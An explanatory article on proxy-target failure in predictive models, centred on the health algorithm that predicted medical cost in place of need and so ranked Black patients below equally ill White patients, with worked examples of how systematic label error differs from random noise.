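# Proxy-target failure: why predicting the wrong outcome mis-prioritises people systematically

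## What a target, a proxy and a label are

Proxy-target failure is a design fault in a predictive model. It arises when an organisation wants to rank people by one quantity but has no record of it, so it trains the model on another quantity that it does record. For instance, American health-care organisations have looked for the patients who most need extra care by predicting which will cost the most. Developers of risk tools for criminal courts want to estimate who will commit another crime, but they train on arrests. Such a model can predict costs or arrests accurately and still rank people with less need or risk above people with more.

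Models of this kind help decide who gets medical care, a job interview, a university place or a visit from a fraud investigator. Much of the debate about bias in these models is about their inputs (such as whether they should use someone's postcode) or the mix of people in the training data. Researchers who study proxy-target failure look instead at the outcome a model predicts, and argue that a badly chosen outcome produces errors that differ systematically between groups.

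### From records to a ranking

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe an employer who wants to hire "good" sales staff. Personnel files don't record who is "good", so the employer instead uses sales figures, which are easier to monitor.

Suppose a chain of shops uses a model to choose which job applicants to interview. It collects the application forms of everyone it hired over the past ten years and matches each form with that person's first-year sales. The forms are the model's inputs. The sales figure is the label, meaning the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Training searches for the formula that predicts sales from the forms with the smallest average error. The formula then gives each new applicant a score, which is in effect an estimate of the average first-year sales of past staff with similar forms. The chain interviews the fifty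 applicants with the highest scores, and the score of the fiftieth is the cutoff.

What the chain cares about is skill with customers. That is the target: the quantity on which the decision is meant to depend. First-year sales are a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the target. Following the notation of Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, write Y* for the unobserved target, Y for the observed proxy and X for the inputs. A well-trained model gives the score

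s(x) = E[Y | X = x],

the expected value of the proxy for a person with inputs x, and the chain selects everyone with s(x) ≥ c, where c is the cutoff. Y* appears in neither expression.

In an invented example, applicants state on the form which hours they can work, and parents of young children, who can rarely work Saturdays, have always ended up on quiet weekday shifts. An average seller sells £100,000 worth of goods a year on the busy shifts and £80,000 on the quiet ones. If the form also gives a good indication of ability, a parent who is 10% better than average scores 88,000 and ranks below an average applicant without children, who scores 100,000. This is mis-prioritisation, the ranking of people with less of the target above people with more of it.

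Checking the model's calibration for sales, a common kind of check, would not have caught the mistake. A score is calibrated for an outcome if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. The chain's model is calibrated for sales because parents who score 88,000 sell £88,000 worth on average, and so do the other applicants with that score. But the parents at that score are 10 per cent better than the average seller and the others are 12 per cent worse, so the model is badly calibrated for skill. Calling a model "calibrated" is therefore not very informative unless the outcome is named. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health-care organisations, bases its definition of bias on calibration for the target, under which two people with the same score should have the same basic needs.

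Whether a recorded quantity is a proxy depends on the decision the prediction informs. If the chain wanted only to forecast next year's revenue under the current rota, sales would be the target and the model would be predicting the right outcome.

The target is often something nobody can observe directly, such as skill, need or creditworthiness. Psychologists call such an attribute a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is meant to capture. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) applies the term to models, where it means the degree to which a model predicts the construct its designers intended. Other targets are concrete but hard to record. The table gives examples of both kinds.

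| Decision | Target | Proxy in the records | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating, combined with the resources the patient will probably use | Obermeyer and colleagues |
| Clinic scheduling | The patient chooses not to come | Any missed appointment | Obermeyer and colleagues |
| Assessment of knee pain | Severity of osteoarthritis | Severity that a radiologist sees on an X-ray | Obermeyer and colleagues |
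| Judging staff | Job performance | Supervisors' reviews | Guerdan and colleagues |
| Checks on welfare claims | Deliberate fraud | Any inaccuracy in the claim, honest mistakes included | Coston |

The failure has several names. Obermeyer and colleagues call it "label choice bias", and *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) uses "target misalignment". Guerdan and colleagues prefer "target variable bias", a broader term that also covers cases where an earlier decision changed the outcome. The most common name is probably "label bias", the distortion in a model's predictions caused by training on a label with systematic error.

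### Three problems that look similar

Researchers on fairness also use the word "proxy" for an input that stands in for a protected trait. *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* gives the example of a first name, which tracks gender because parents often choose names by gender. A postcode can track race in the same way. Names and postcodes are inputs, part of X, and the obvious remedy is to delete them. Deleting a few inputs seldom fixes proxy-target failure, because the failure lies in Y. The health-cost algorithm used no race or income variables, as Obermeyer and colleagues point out, and it still accurately predicted the difference in cost between Black and White patients. They add that when the label does match the target, race and postcode may be worth including, since they can improve the prediction.

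A hospital model in *AI pitfalls and what not to do* shows how easily the two get mixed up. The model predicted length of stay so that case managers could concentrate on patients likely to leave soon. It associated less affluent postcodes with longer stays, which would have steered case managers away from poorer patients, and its developers abandoned it before deployment. A short predicted stay was itself a stand-in for "would benefit from a case manager", which is easy to miss because the postcode seems to be the problem. Without the postcode, any other input that goes with poverty could have had much the same effect.

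Inputs that reveal group membership matter because an error in the label gets into the scores through them. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) measured this in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, using 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, as the truth, then falsified them by adding b points on average to each man's score and subtracting b points from each woman's. They trained a model on the falsified scores, using numerical summaries of the application text and leaving out gender and other explicit demographic entries. They then altered names, pronouns and similar cues so that the same application read as a man's or a woman's, and compared the two predictions. In their formula, the injected error adds 2b × 0.91 to the gap between the two predictions, and the measured gap broadly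 followed it. The 0.91 is how much the altered cues moved the estimated probability that the applicant was male. If the text had carried no trace of gender, this factor would have been zero and the model could not have passed on the error in this way. But a simple model could predict the applicants' gender from the summaries almost perfectly.

A model can also have the right target but predict it poorly for some people. The *Playbook*'s standard example is the pulse oximeter, which measures how much light the skin absorbs and converts the reading into an estimate of blood oxygen. The *Playbook* reports that the device performs poorly in Black patients, likely because its developers trained it on mostly White patients. Blood oxygen is what the doctor wants to know, so better data from the patients it fails could fix the device. More data on Black patients would not fix a model that predicts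 cost, because it would only improve the estimate of what those patients cost. The *Playbook* also reports that wrong targets were far more common than failures like the oximeter's in its team's work with dozens of organisations, though this is one team's experience, mostly in health care, and not a survey of models in use.

Random mistakes in labels are the third source of confusion. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who watched three hours of television a day but reports two hours in one survey and four in the next. Such mistakes scatter around the true value, so averaging enough repeated answers would remove them. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) compares two sources of data on height. Readings from an unbiased ruler err a little in both directions, while heights on dating websites err upwards. Both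 sexes exaggerate, but men do so more often and by more, so averaging more profiles will not give men's true average height. Error is called differential when, among people with the same true value, the average error differs between groups.

Whether a label's error is random or systematic affects whether a designer should give the model more information. According to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024), more information generally improves a model's predictions of the truth when the label differs from the truth only by independent noise. When the error is systematic, more information can make those predictions worse, even as it improves predictions of the label.

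### Where the idea comes from

Psychologists worked on this problem long before anyone trained a model on hospital bills. They usually validated a test by correlating it with a criterion, an independent measure that everyone accepted as correct. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) asked what to do when no such criterion exists. They imagined checking a drawing test, in which counting dots was supposed to indicate "compulsive rigidity", against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist had rated one easy-going patient as rigid because the man had leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, which is hardly better evidence than counting dots. Cronbach and Meehl proposed testing whether a whole pattern of evidence fits the theory of the trait, instead of searching for a single criterion. The test should correlate with other measures where the theory predicts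 a correlation, and show little correlation where it predicts none.

Early theorists did not think proxies were bad in themselves. The mercury thermometer began as a substitute for the human sense of hot and cold, proved more consistent, and eventually replaced it. Later theorists held that validity depends on how people interpret and use a score, a view that *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises. On that view, sales figures may be valid for planning stock but invalid for choosing staff.

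The management paper *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, describes organisations that reward one thing while hoping for another. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but reward publications. An insurance company that wanted performance got attendance instead, because outstanding workers earned a rise of 5 per cent and above-average ones 4 per cent, but anyone absent or late three times in six months lost the whole rise. One cause Kerr lists is managers' fascination with "objective" criteria that are simple and countable. This closely resembles predicting the wrong label, except that the harm Kerr describes comes from employees responding to the reward, while a model with the wrong label misranks people even if none of them has heard of it.

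How do competent people come to choose a poor label? Passi and Barocas spent six months with a corporate data science team and followed a project on car loans for people with weak credit. The company sold dealers the details of would-be borrowers and wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. The staff took quality to mean that a dealer could finance the person. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores, and since market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly raised the chance of approval, the task became to predict who was above 500. Passi and Barocas call the result a chain of proxies. Each link was a reasonable answer to a shortage of data, and nobody at any point sat down to choose between a fair target and an unfair one. (The models could barely separate people close to 500, and the company halted the project.)

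Jacobs and Wallach brought the psychologists' tools into computer science. They argue that many of the harms studied as unfairness come from a mismatch between a construct and the measurements used for it. For example, COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts, defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years", so it counts false arrests as crimes and misses undetected crimes. They insist that construct validity is a matter of degree and must be supported by argument.

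Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) adapted Kerr's title to prediction in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*. They argue that models trained on mismeasured proxies can "reproduce and scale up racial bias" through a mechanism that differs from the others in the literature and is harder to detect.

### The argument in five premises

Together, these strands form a five-premise argument that predicting the wrong outcome mis-prioritises people systematically, whereas random errors would largely cancel out.

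1. The label is not the target. The outcome in the records differs from the quantity on which the decision is meant to depend.
2. The gap differs between groups. Among people with the same level of the target, members of one group have a higher recorded outcome, on average, than members of another.
3. Ranking passes the gap on to decisions. The scores estimate the label, error included, and the cutoff turns a difference in scores into a difference in who is selected.
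4. The usual checks do not reveal it. Developers test a model against the same kind of label they trained it on, and a model that reproduces the label's error does well on the test.
5. Deployment multiplies it. One model applies the same error to everyone it ranks, wherever organisations use it.

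## The health algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

The best-documented case of proxy-target failure is a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, reported that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. They found that this was because the algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost, and the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients.

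Companies usually keep the data and methods behind their algorithms secret, so outside researchers can show that two groups get different results but rarely why. This team had the algorithm's scores, inputs and label, as well as the patients' later medical records, so it could test nearly every step of the argument on a product in use.

### The programme and the score

High-risk care management programmes give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programmes are expensive, so health systems want to give places to the patients who will benefit most. Benefit is hard to estimate because it depends on how the same patient would fare with and without the programme. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest need for care will benefit most, and they predict need instead, which is easier.

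Insurance claims record spending but not need. Obermeyer, an emergency physician and professor at Berkeley, told Scientific American in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that cost is "a very efficient way to summarize" a person's needs, and that many datasets include it in a form that needs no cleaning. Predicting cost was standard in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply this whole class of tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

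The algorithm predicted a patient's total medical spending for the coming year from one year of insurance claims, which covered age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. It did not use race. The health system in the study automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who received some background information on each patient and decided whether the programme would help.

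The researchers studied all primary care patients at a large academic hospital who were on risk-based contracts between 2013 and 2015. The main sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, followed for 11,929 and 88,080 patient-years respectively (one patient-year is one patient followed for one calendar year). Their average age was about 51. All had insurance, 71.2% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers people over 65. Patients reported their own race. The researchers counted anyone who identified as Black as Black, and counted patients as White only if they reported no other race or ethnicity.

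They then tested the score's calibration for both the patient's health and the patient's costs in the year the score refers to.

### Equal scores, equal costs, unequal health

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital identified patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients, a difference of 26.3%.

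A count of conditions is a crude measure, because it gives mild high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure. The researchers therefore compared blood tests and blood pressure readings too. At any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the past few months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier clinical trials and long-term studies, the researchers calculated that the blood pressure gap implies a 7.6% difference in overall mortality, and the blood sugar gap a 30% difference.

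The care programme might have distorted these comparisons because it went to patients with high scores. If it had quickly improved their health, their records for that year would show the programme's effect as well as the need the score was supposed to predict. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect.

Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who tested only how well the score predicted cost would have missed the problem.

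Both results can hold because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose each condition adds $3,000 a year to a White patient's bill, and a Black patient with the same number of conditions costs $1,800 less. A White patient with three conditions then costs $9,000, and a Black patient would need 3.6 conditions to cost as much. A model that predicts both bills perfectly gives these two patients the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that predicting costs accurately "necessarily means being racially biased on health".

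The $1,801 gap shrank to $1,144 when the researchers held constant patients' specific conditions, not just the number of conditions. So roughly a third of the gap arose because Black patients' conditions tended to be cheaper to treat. The rest remained between patients with the same diagnoses.

Black patients also generated less spending on inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. They averaged 0.35 emergency visits a year against 0.19 for White patients, and 4.3 outpatient visits against 4.9. Lack of insurance cannot explain these differences, because everyone in the sample was insured. The researchers cite other studies on transport, jobs, child care, distrust of doctors and doctors' prejudice as possible explanations, but did not try to estimate how much each contributed here.

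The algorithm disadvantaged Black patients compared with White patients who were equally ill, but someone who looked only at overall figures for each group might conclude that it favoured them. Black patients in the sample were sicker, with an average of 1.9 chronic conditions against 1.2 for White patients, and they cost more, at $8,442 a year against $7,540. Their average score was slightly higher, at the 52nd percentile against the 50th. They made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic cutoff. The comparison between equally ill patients is the one that matters if the places are meant for people with the greatest need.

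### How many patients the error displaced

To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a list without the gap in health. They swapped a White patient above the cutoff for a sicker Black patient below it, measuring health by the number of chronic conditions. They repeated this until the next White patient due to leave the list was as ill as the next Black patient due to join it. With the cutoff at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of the list from 17.7% to 46.5%. The share also rose at every other cutoff above the median.

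The 46.5% figure shows how badly the score ranked Black patients against White patients around the cutoff, but it is a poor guide to whom a better model would select. The procedure only replaces White patients with Black patients, so it never adds a sick White patient whom the score also missed or removes a relatively healthy Black patient who was already on the list. It also relies on conditions that doctors recorded during the year in question, which would not have been available to any model in advance. The study's next experiment tests whom a better model would select, and gives a much lower number.

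### Changing only the label

The strongest evidence that the label caused the problem comes from three new models that the researchers trained on the hospital's own data. They trained all three in the same way and left race out of the inputs each time. Only the label changed:

- total cost during the year;
- avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays;
- health, measured by the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year.

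The researchers trained each model on a random two-thirds of the sample and tested it on the remaining third. For each model, they calculated what share of the test group's cost and illness was accounted for by patients scoring at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label the model learned | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active conditions | Black patients in the top group |
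|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label and reasonably well on the other two. The model trained to predict chronic conditions captured nearly as much avoidable cost as the model trained to predict total cost (18.2% against 18.7%), yet its top group had almost twice the share of Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues call the performance of the models "notably similar". That slightly overstates the similarity, since the conditions model captured about a quarter less of total spending than the cost model did, which would matter to a health system concerned only with its budget. Even so, the choice of label changed the racial make-up of the top group far more than it changed the models' accuracy.

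The avoidable-cost model shows that a label measured in dollars need not be as skewed as total spending. Switching from total to avoidable cost closed more than half the distance between 14.1% and 26.7%. This is probably because Black patients' spending leaned towards emergency care, which avoidable cost includes, and away from surgery and specialists, which count towards total cost. Avoidable cost may also be closer to what the programme is for. According to the researchers, evidence on care management shows that it does not reduce costs overall. It works mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and it increases some other spending, such as primary care and help at home. (Whether saving money was a legitimate goal in its own right is a separate dispute.)

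The 14.1% in the table need not match the 17.7% for the commercial algorithm. The first figure comes from a cost model that the researchers trained at one hospital, while the manufacturer trained its product on national data.

### What the doctors corrected

The score alone did not decide who was enrolled, so doctors could in principle have corrected its mistakes. The researchers could use the hospital's records to check whether doctors had done so.

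Patients in the programme made up 1.3% of the sample. The automatic cutoff identified about 3%, so most of those patients can't have enrolled. Enrolment depended heavily on doctors' decisions, along with administrative matters such as which practice a patient attended, whether the patient lived in a nursing home and whether their insurance had been continuous. Of the enrolled patients, 19.2% were Black.

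The researchers compared this with four simulated rules that filled the same number of places. The first rule kept the real enrolment rate at each percentile of the original score but chose patients at random within the percentile, and the resulting group was 18.3% Black. The second kept the same rates but chose the patients with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions within each percentile, which raised the Black share to 26.9%. The other two rules ignored the original score. The Black share was 17.2% when the rule enrolled the patients with the highest predicted cost and 29.2% when it enrolled those with the worst predicted health.

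| Who gets the places | Black patients | Share of all active conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who actually enrolled | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Lottery within each percentile of the score | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health within each percentile | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors "redress a small part of the algorithm's bias", far less than a new label would. Even that small part is uncertain, because their test of the difference between actual enrolment and the lottery gave a p-value of 0.83. This is no real evidence that the doctors' choices were better for Black patients than random selection.

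The last column of the table shows that the patients who enrolled had 3.3% of all the active chronic conditions in the population, about the same as the lottery's 3.4%. Filling the same number of places by predicted health would have reached 7.6%, and about seven in ten of those patients would not have been Black. The cost label therefore also caused the programme to miss many sick White patients. The doctors may, however, have known things that the records did not contain, such as who was willing to take part, and the researchers acknowledge that their simulations leave out such human factors.

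### The manufacturer's replication

The researchers had no contact with the company behind the algorithm until they had finished their analysis. When they sent it their results, the company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same pattern. By one measure of bias, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. This is a total across the dataset, so it can't be compared directly with the gap of one condition per patient at the hospital's cutoff.

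The two sides then tried a new label together. They kept the inputs (still without race), the sample and the training process, but replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell from 48,772 conditions to 7,758, an 84% reduction.

A large fall was to be expected, because the new label partly measured health, which the company also used to measure the bias. It is more useful to know that the team didn't need a special fairness technique or a new kind of model, and didn't have to drop cost entirely. But the 84% figure comes from scores calculated on past records, so it doesn't show that the new label got any patient a place in a programme or improved anyone's health.

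### Limits of the study

All the detailed results come from one health system. The manufacturer's replication is good evidence that the gap in health exists nationally among people with commercial insurance, but much weaker evidence for the other findings, such as how little the doctors corrected, which could depend on local practice and how one hospital ran its programme.

The number of recorded conditions is also only a proxy for illness, because a doctor has to see a patient before a diagnosis can appear in the records. It may well err in the same direction as cost, since people who struggle to reach a doctor will have missing diagnoses as well as small bills. If so, Black patients were even sicker than the records suggested, and the real gap at the cutoff was larger than 4.8 conditions against 3.8. Blood tests show how severe a disease is without relying on a doctor's diagnosis, but only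 for patients who have been tested. A model trained to predict recorded conditions will miss the same undiagnosed illnesses, so the relabelled version improves on cost but is still an imperfect measure of need.

The study mainly compares Black and White patients. Results for patients of other races are in supplementary tables, and the way the study classified patients made it impossible to examine those who belong to more than one racial or ethnic group. In written testimony to the US Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) argued that the same bias affects poorer, rural and less-educated patients, and anyone else who gets less care than they need. This follows if those groups have lower medical costs than other patients at the same level of illness, but the 2019 study did not measure this.

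The study compares how ill patients were, not how much the programme would have helped them. The researchers adopted the health systems' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most. If an extra nurse could not help some very ill patients, the best list of patients for the programme would differ from a ranking by number of conditions. Even then, the patients who benefit most would be unlikely to be the ones with the highest bills.

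### What has happened since 2019

The published study did not name the algorithm or its developer. In 2019, eight of the largest American health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined Scientific American's requests for comment. By then, the researchers had begun working unpaid with the developer, hoping to put a better label into a future version of the product.

It is unclear whether the corrected model went into use. A speaker in NIHCM's *The Power and Promise of AI for Health Equity*, a webinar from the foundation that funded the original study, said that the model had since been redeveloped. NCQA's *Dissecting Algorithmic Bias*, a summary of a later talk by Obermeyer, reports that the algorithm became 84% less biased once it was retrained to predict health, but that figure comes from the 2019 experiment with the mixed index. Neither account establishes which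 label the product on sale now predicts.

There is better evidence about the wider industry, though most of it comes from Obermeyer himself. After the study appeared, Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker wrote to executives at major insurance companies. In 2024 Obermeyer testified to the Senate Finance Committee that he believed the letters had had a great impact, but that "many of the biased algorithms we studied remain in use today". He added that many developers still sell cost-prediction models under the description of predicting "health risks" or "health needs". A hospital that buys such a model may not know to look for a gap between label and target.

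He asked the committee to use the buying power of public programmes such as Medicare. They would pay for an algorithm only if its developer was open about what it predicts and it proved accurate on independent data, both overall and within protected groups. He mentioned in the same testimony that he had co-founded a company, Dandelion Health, that offers such evaluations for free. He has worked with regulators and state attorneys general, so he is well placed to say that biased algorithms remain in use, but he named no products and gave no count.

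KFF's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* cites a 2025 survey across 16 states in which 84% of health insurers reported using AI, although that figure covers far more than care-management scores. In KFF's June 2026 podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, Obermeyer discussed bias in patient management and how far the industry had come since his study.

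## Why some proxy errors average out and others do not

A medical bill depends partly on chance factors, such as which hospital was nearest or whether a lab had to repeat a test. The resulting errors don't necessarily favour any group, unlike the lower spending on Black patients that distorted the health algorithm's label.

A formula separates the two kinds of error. Write T for a person's level of the target and P for the recorded proxy (Y* and Y in the earlier notation). For a member of group g,

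P = T + b(g) + e

The offset, b(g), is the average error for people in group g. The noise, e, averages zero and is unrelated to a person's group or level of need.

The error is differential if the offset varies between groups and non-differential if every group has the same offset, meaning that people with the same target value T have the same distribution of the proxy P in every group. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, link differential error to proxies that arise differently in different groups.

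An error can be systematic without being differential. If everyone on a dating website added exactly 3 cm to their height, the ranking by height would still be correct. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, points out that a shift like this matters only when the cutoff is a fixed number. Accepting everyone over 180 cm would let in more people, but taking the tallest fifty would select the same people as before.

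A small error that differs between groups can distort an estimate more than a lot of random noise. In *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials*, Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) took a trial in which iron supplements raised pregnant women's haemoglobin by 6.9 grams per litre and simulated it 50,000 times with worse measurements. Noise that widened the spread of readings by 75% left the average estimate at about 6.9, although the simulated trials missed the effect more often (38% of the time, up from 20%). When the readings were also 5% too high in the supplement group alone, the average estimate rose to 13.3, because 5% of a typical reading is about 6 grams per litre, almost as much as the effect itself. A larger trial would make up for the noise but not for the 5% error, since systematic error would be present "even in an infinitely large study" (EFSA, *Scientific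 Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*).

### What training does to each kind of error

Training a model on a proxy resembles running a very large study. With enough data, the score for a person with inputs x approaches

E[P | x] = E[T | x] + Σ b(g) · Pr(g | x)

where the sum runs over the groups. The noise has gone, because it averages zero among people with the same inputs. If 100 patients have identical inputs and each one's label is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2, their average is off by only about 0.02. The offset remains, weighted by the probability that a person with those inputs belongs to the group. (The 0.91 in the admissions experiment was a weight of this kind.) *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) gives the equivalent result for linear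 regression: error unrelated to the inputs and the true outcome leaves the expected coefficients unchanged, while error correlated with them distorts predictions systematically.

Yes-or-no labels behave similarly. Suppose a hospital predicts readmissions, and its clerks enter the wrong answer for a random tenth of patients. A patient whose true probability of readmission is p then gets a score of 0.1 + 0.8p. The scores move towards 0.5 but stay in the right order, and Guerdan and colleagues note that such uniform error still allows an unbiased estimate of the target. If the clerks instead miss 10% of readmissions in one group and 40% in another, and the inputs reveal the group, the scores become 0.9p and 0.6p. A patient in the first group with a true risk of 50% then scores 0.45 and outranks a patient in the second group with a true risk of 70%, who scores 0.42.

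Some labels are human ratings, and organisations often average several of them to make them more reliable. Arbuzov gives the variance of the average error of k judges as

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

where σ² is the variance of one judge's error and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two judges. If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance shrinks towards nothing as the panel grows. It can never fall below ρσ², however. In Arbuzov's example, twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would, while their averaged noise falls to 0.29 of a single judge's. The panel's ratings become steadier but remain almost as biased. Checking whether the judges agree would not help, because a bias they all share never shows up as disagreement.

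### Two proxies with the same correlation

An invented example shows how each kind of error affects a ranking. Suppose a programme has places for 3% of a population of 100,000, and group B makes up 20% of that population. Need has the same distribution in group B as in everyone else, a normal curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the programme selected people by need, 20% of those selected would therefore be from group B.

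The programme has two proxies to choose from. The noisy proxy adds independent noise with variance 0.04 to each person's need. The skewed proxy has no noise but subtracts 0.5 from the need of every member of B.

Subtracting 0.5 from the scores of a fifth of the population adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.04 to the proxy's variance, the same amount as the noise adds. Both proxies therefore correlate with need at 1/√1.04, or about 0.98.

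To find the skewed proxy's cutoff, write Q(z) for the share of a standard normal curve above z and solve

0.8 · Q(c) + 0.2 · Q(c + 0.5) = 0.03

The cutoff is c = 1.81, so members of B need a true level of 2.31 to get a place, and everyone else needs 1.81. The programme selects about 1.0% of B and 3.5% of the others.

| | Noisy proxy | Skewed proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with need | 0.98 | 0.98 |
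| B's share of the 3,000 places | 20% | 6.9% |
| Members of B selected | 600 | about 210 |
| People missed among the neediest 3,000 | about 530 | about 390 |
| Members of B among those missed | about 110 | all of them |

The noisy proxy misses more of the neediest people in total, about 18% of them in each group. The skewed proxy misses fewer, but they are all in B, where it misses nearly two-thirds of the neediest. Someone who compared only the totals would prefer the skewed proxy.

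If the noisy proxy's errors are independent from year to year, a person who was unlucky one year has a reasonable chance the next, and averaging five years of records cuts the noise variance from 0.04 to 0.008. But averaging five years of the skewed proxy still gives a value 0.5 below the truth, so the same people miss out every year.

Even a correlation of 0.98 between a proxy and its target does not show whether the proxy's errors average out or systematically mis-prioritise one group. Correlation combines errors across the whole population, so a moderate error confined to a fifth of the people barely lowers it.

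### Why a stricter cutoff makes it worse

The skewed proxy does more damage when places are scarcer. The offset stays at 0.5 throughout this table:

| Share of people selected | Need required of others | Need required of B | B's share of places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.10 | 0.40 | 13.8% |
| 10% | 1.21 | 1.71 | 8.8% |
| 3% | 1.81 | 2.31 | 6.9% |
| 0.1% | 3.04 | 3.54 | 4.1% |

The reason is the shape of the normal curve. Moving up half a standard deviation from the middle makes people only slightly rarer, but the same move far out in the tail makes them much rarer. After adjusting for group size, there are e^(−0.5x − 0.125) members of B with a proxy value of x for every person outside B with that value. This ratio is 0.88 when x is 0, 0.36 at 1.81 and 0.19 at 3.04, and each further standard deviation multiplies it by 0.61.

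*A Note on Over- and Under-Representation Among Populations with Normally-Distributed Traits* (2021) proves that for any two different normal distributions, the ratio of one group to the other above a cutoff grows without limit as the cutoff rises. If the spreads are equal, the group with the higher average comes to outnumber the other. In the example, B's share of the places would therefore approach zero.

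Even a tiny bias can matter when the cutoff is strict. An exercise in OnlineStatBook's *Group Differences Demonstration* describes a hypothetical job evaluation that scores men 0.1 standard deviations too high, although men and women are equally suited to the job. The bias explains less than 1% of the variation in scores. But if the employer hires only people who score at least two standard deviations above the women's average, it hires 2.9% of the men and 2.3% of the women. The ratio of these rates is 1.26 to 1, just above the 1.25 that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission treats as a sign of adverse impact.

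How much a stricter cutoff hurts the disadvantaged group depends on the shape of the upper tail of the scores. If scores have a hard upper limit, a strict cutoff can exclude the group completely. In one model in *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (2025), one group's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while bias shrinks the disadvantaged group's range to between 0 and ρ, so any cutoff above ρ would exclude everyone in it. If there are places for 10% of people and ρ is 0.85 or less, the disadvantaged group's selection rate is at most a fifth of the other group's.

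When a distribution has a long tail, a fixed offset matters less as the cutoff rises. *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) studies candidates whose potential follows a power law, in which extreme values are far more common than under a normal curve. Its biased selectors divide the potential of every candidate in one group by a constant, rather than subtracting a fixed amount. If the share of people above x falls as 1/x² and the constant is 1.5, that group's selection rate is 1/1.5², or 44%, of the other group's at every cutoff. Medical spending has a long tail, so the percentages in the table are not forecasts for the health algorithm. Strict cutoffs aggravate an offset under normal curves and others with thin tails, so a designer should check the actual distribution before assuming they do.

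### When noise alone hurts a group

In the worked example, noise harmed B no more than the other group because need and noise had the same distribution in both groups. If either distribution differs, noise can affect the groups unequally even without an offset.

*Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) gives the simplest case. Everyone in it is suitable, and the selectors take anyone who scores above zero on a test whose noise has a standard deviation of 1. In a low-scoring group, 80% of people have a true ability of 1 and 20% have an ability of 2. In a high-scoring group, the proportions are reversed. Noise makes a person with an ability of 1 fail 16% of the time and a person with an ability of 2 fail 2% of the time, in either group. Yet the test wrongly rejects 13% of the low-scoring group and only 5% of the high-scoring group, because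 more of the low-scoring group are close to the cutoff.

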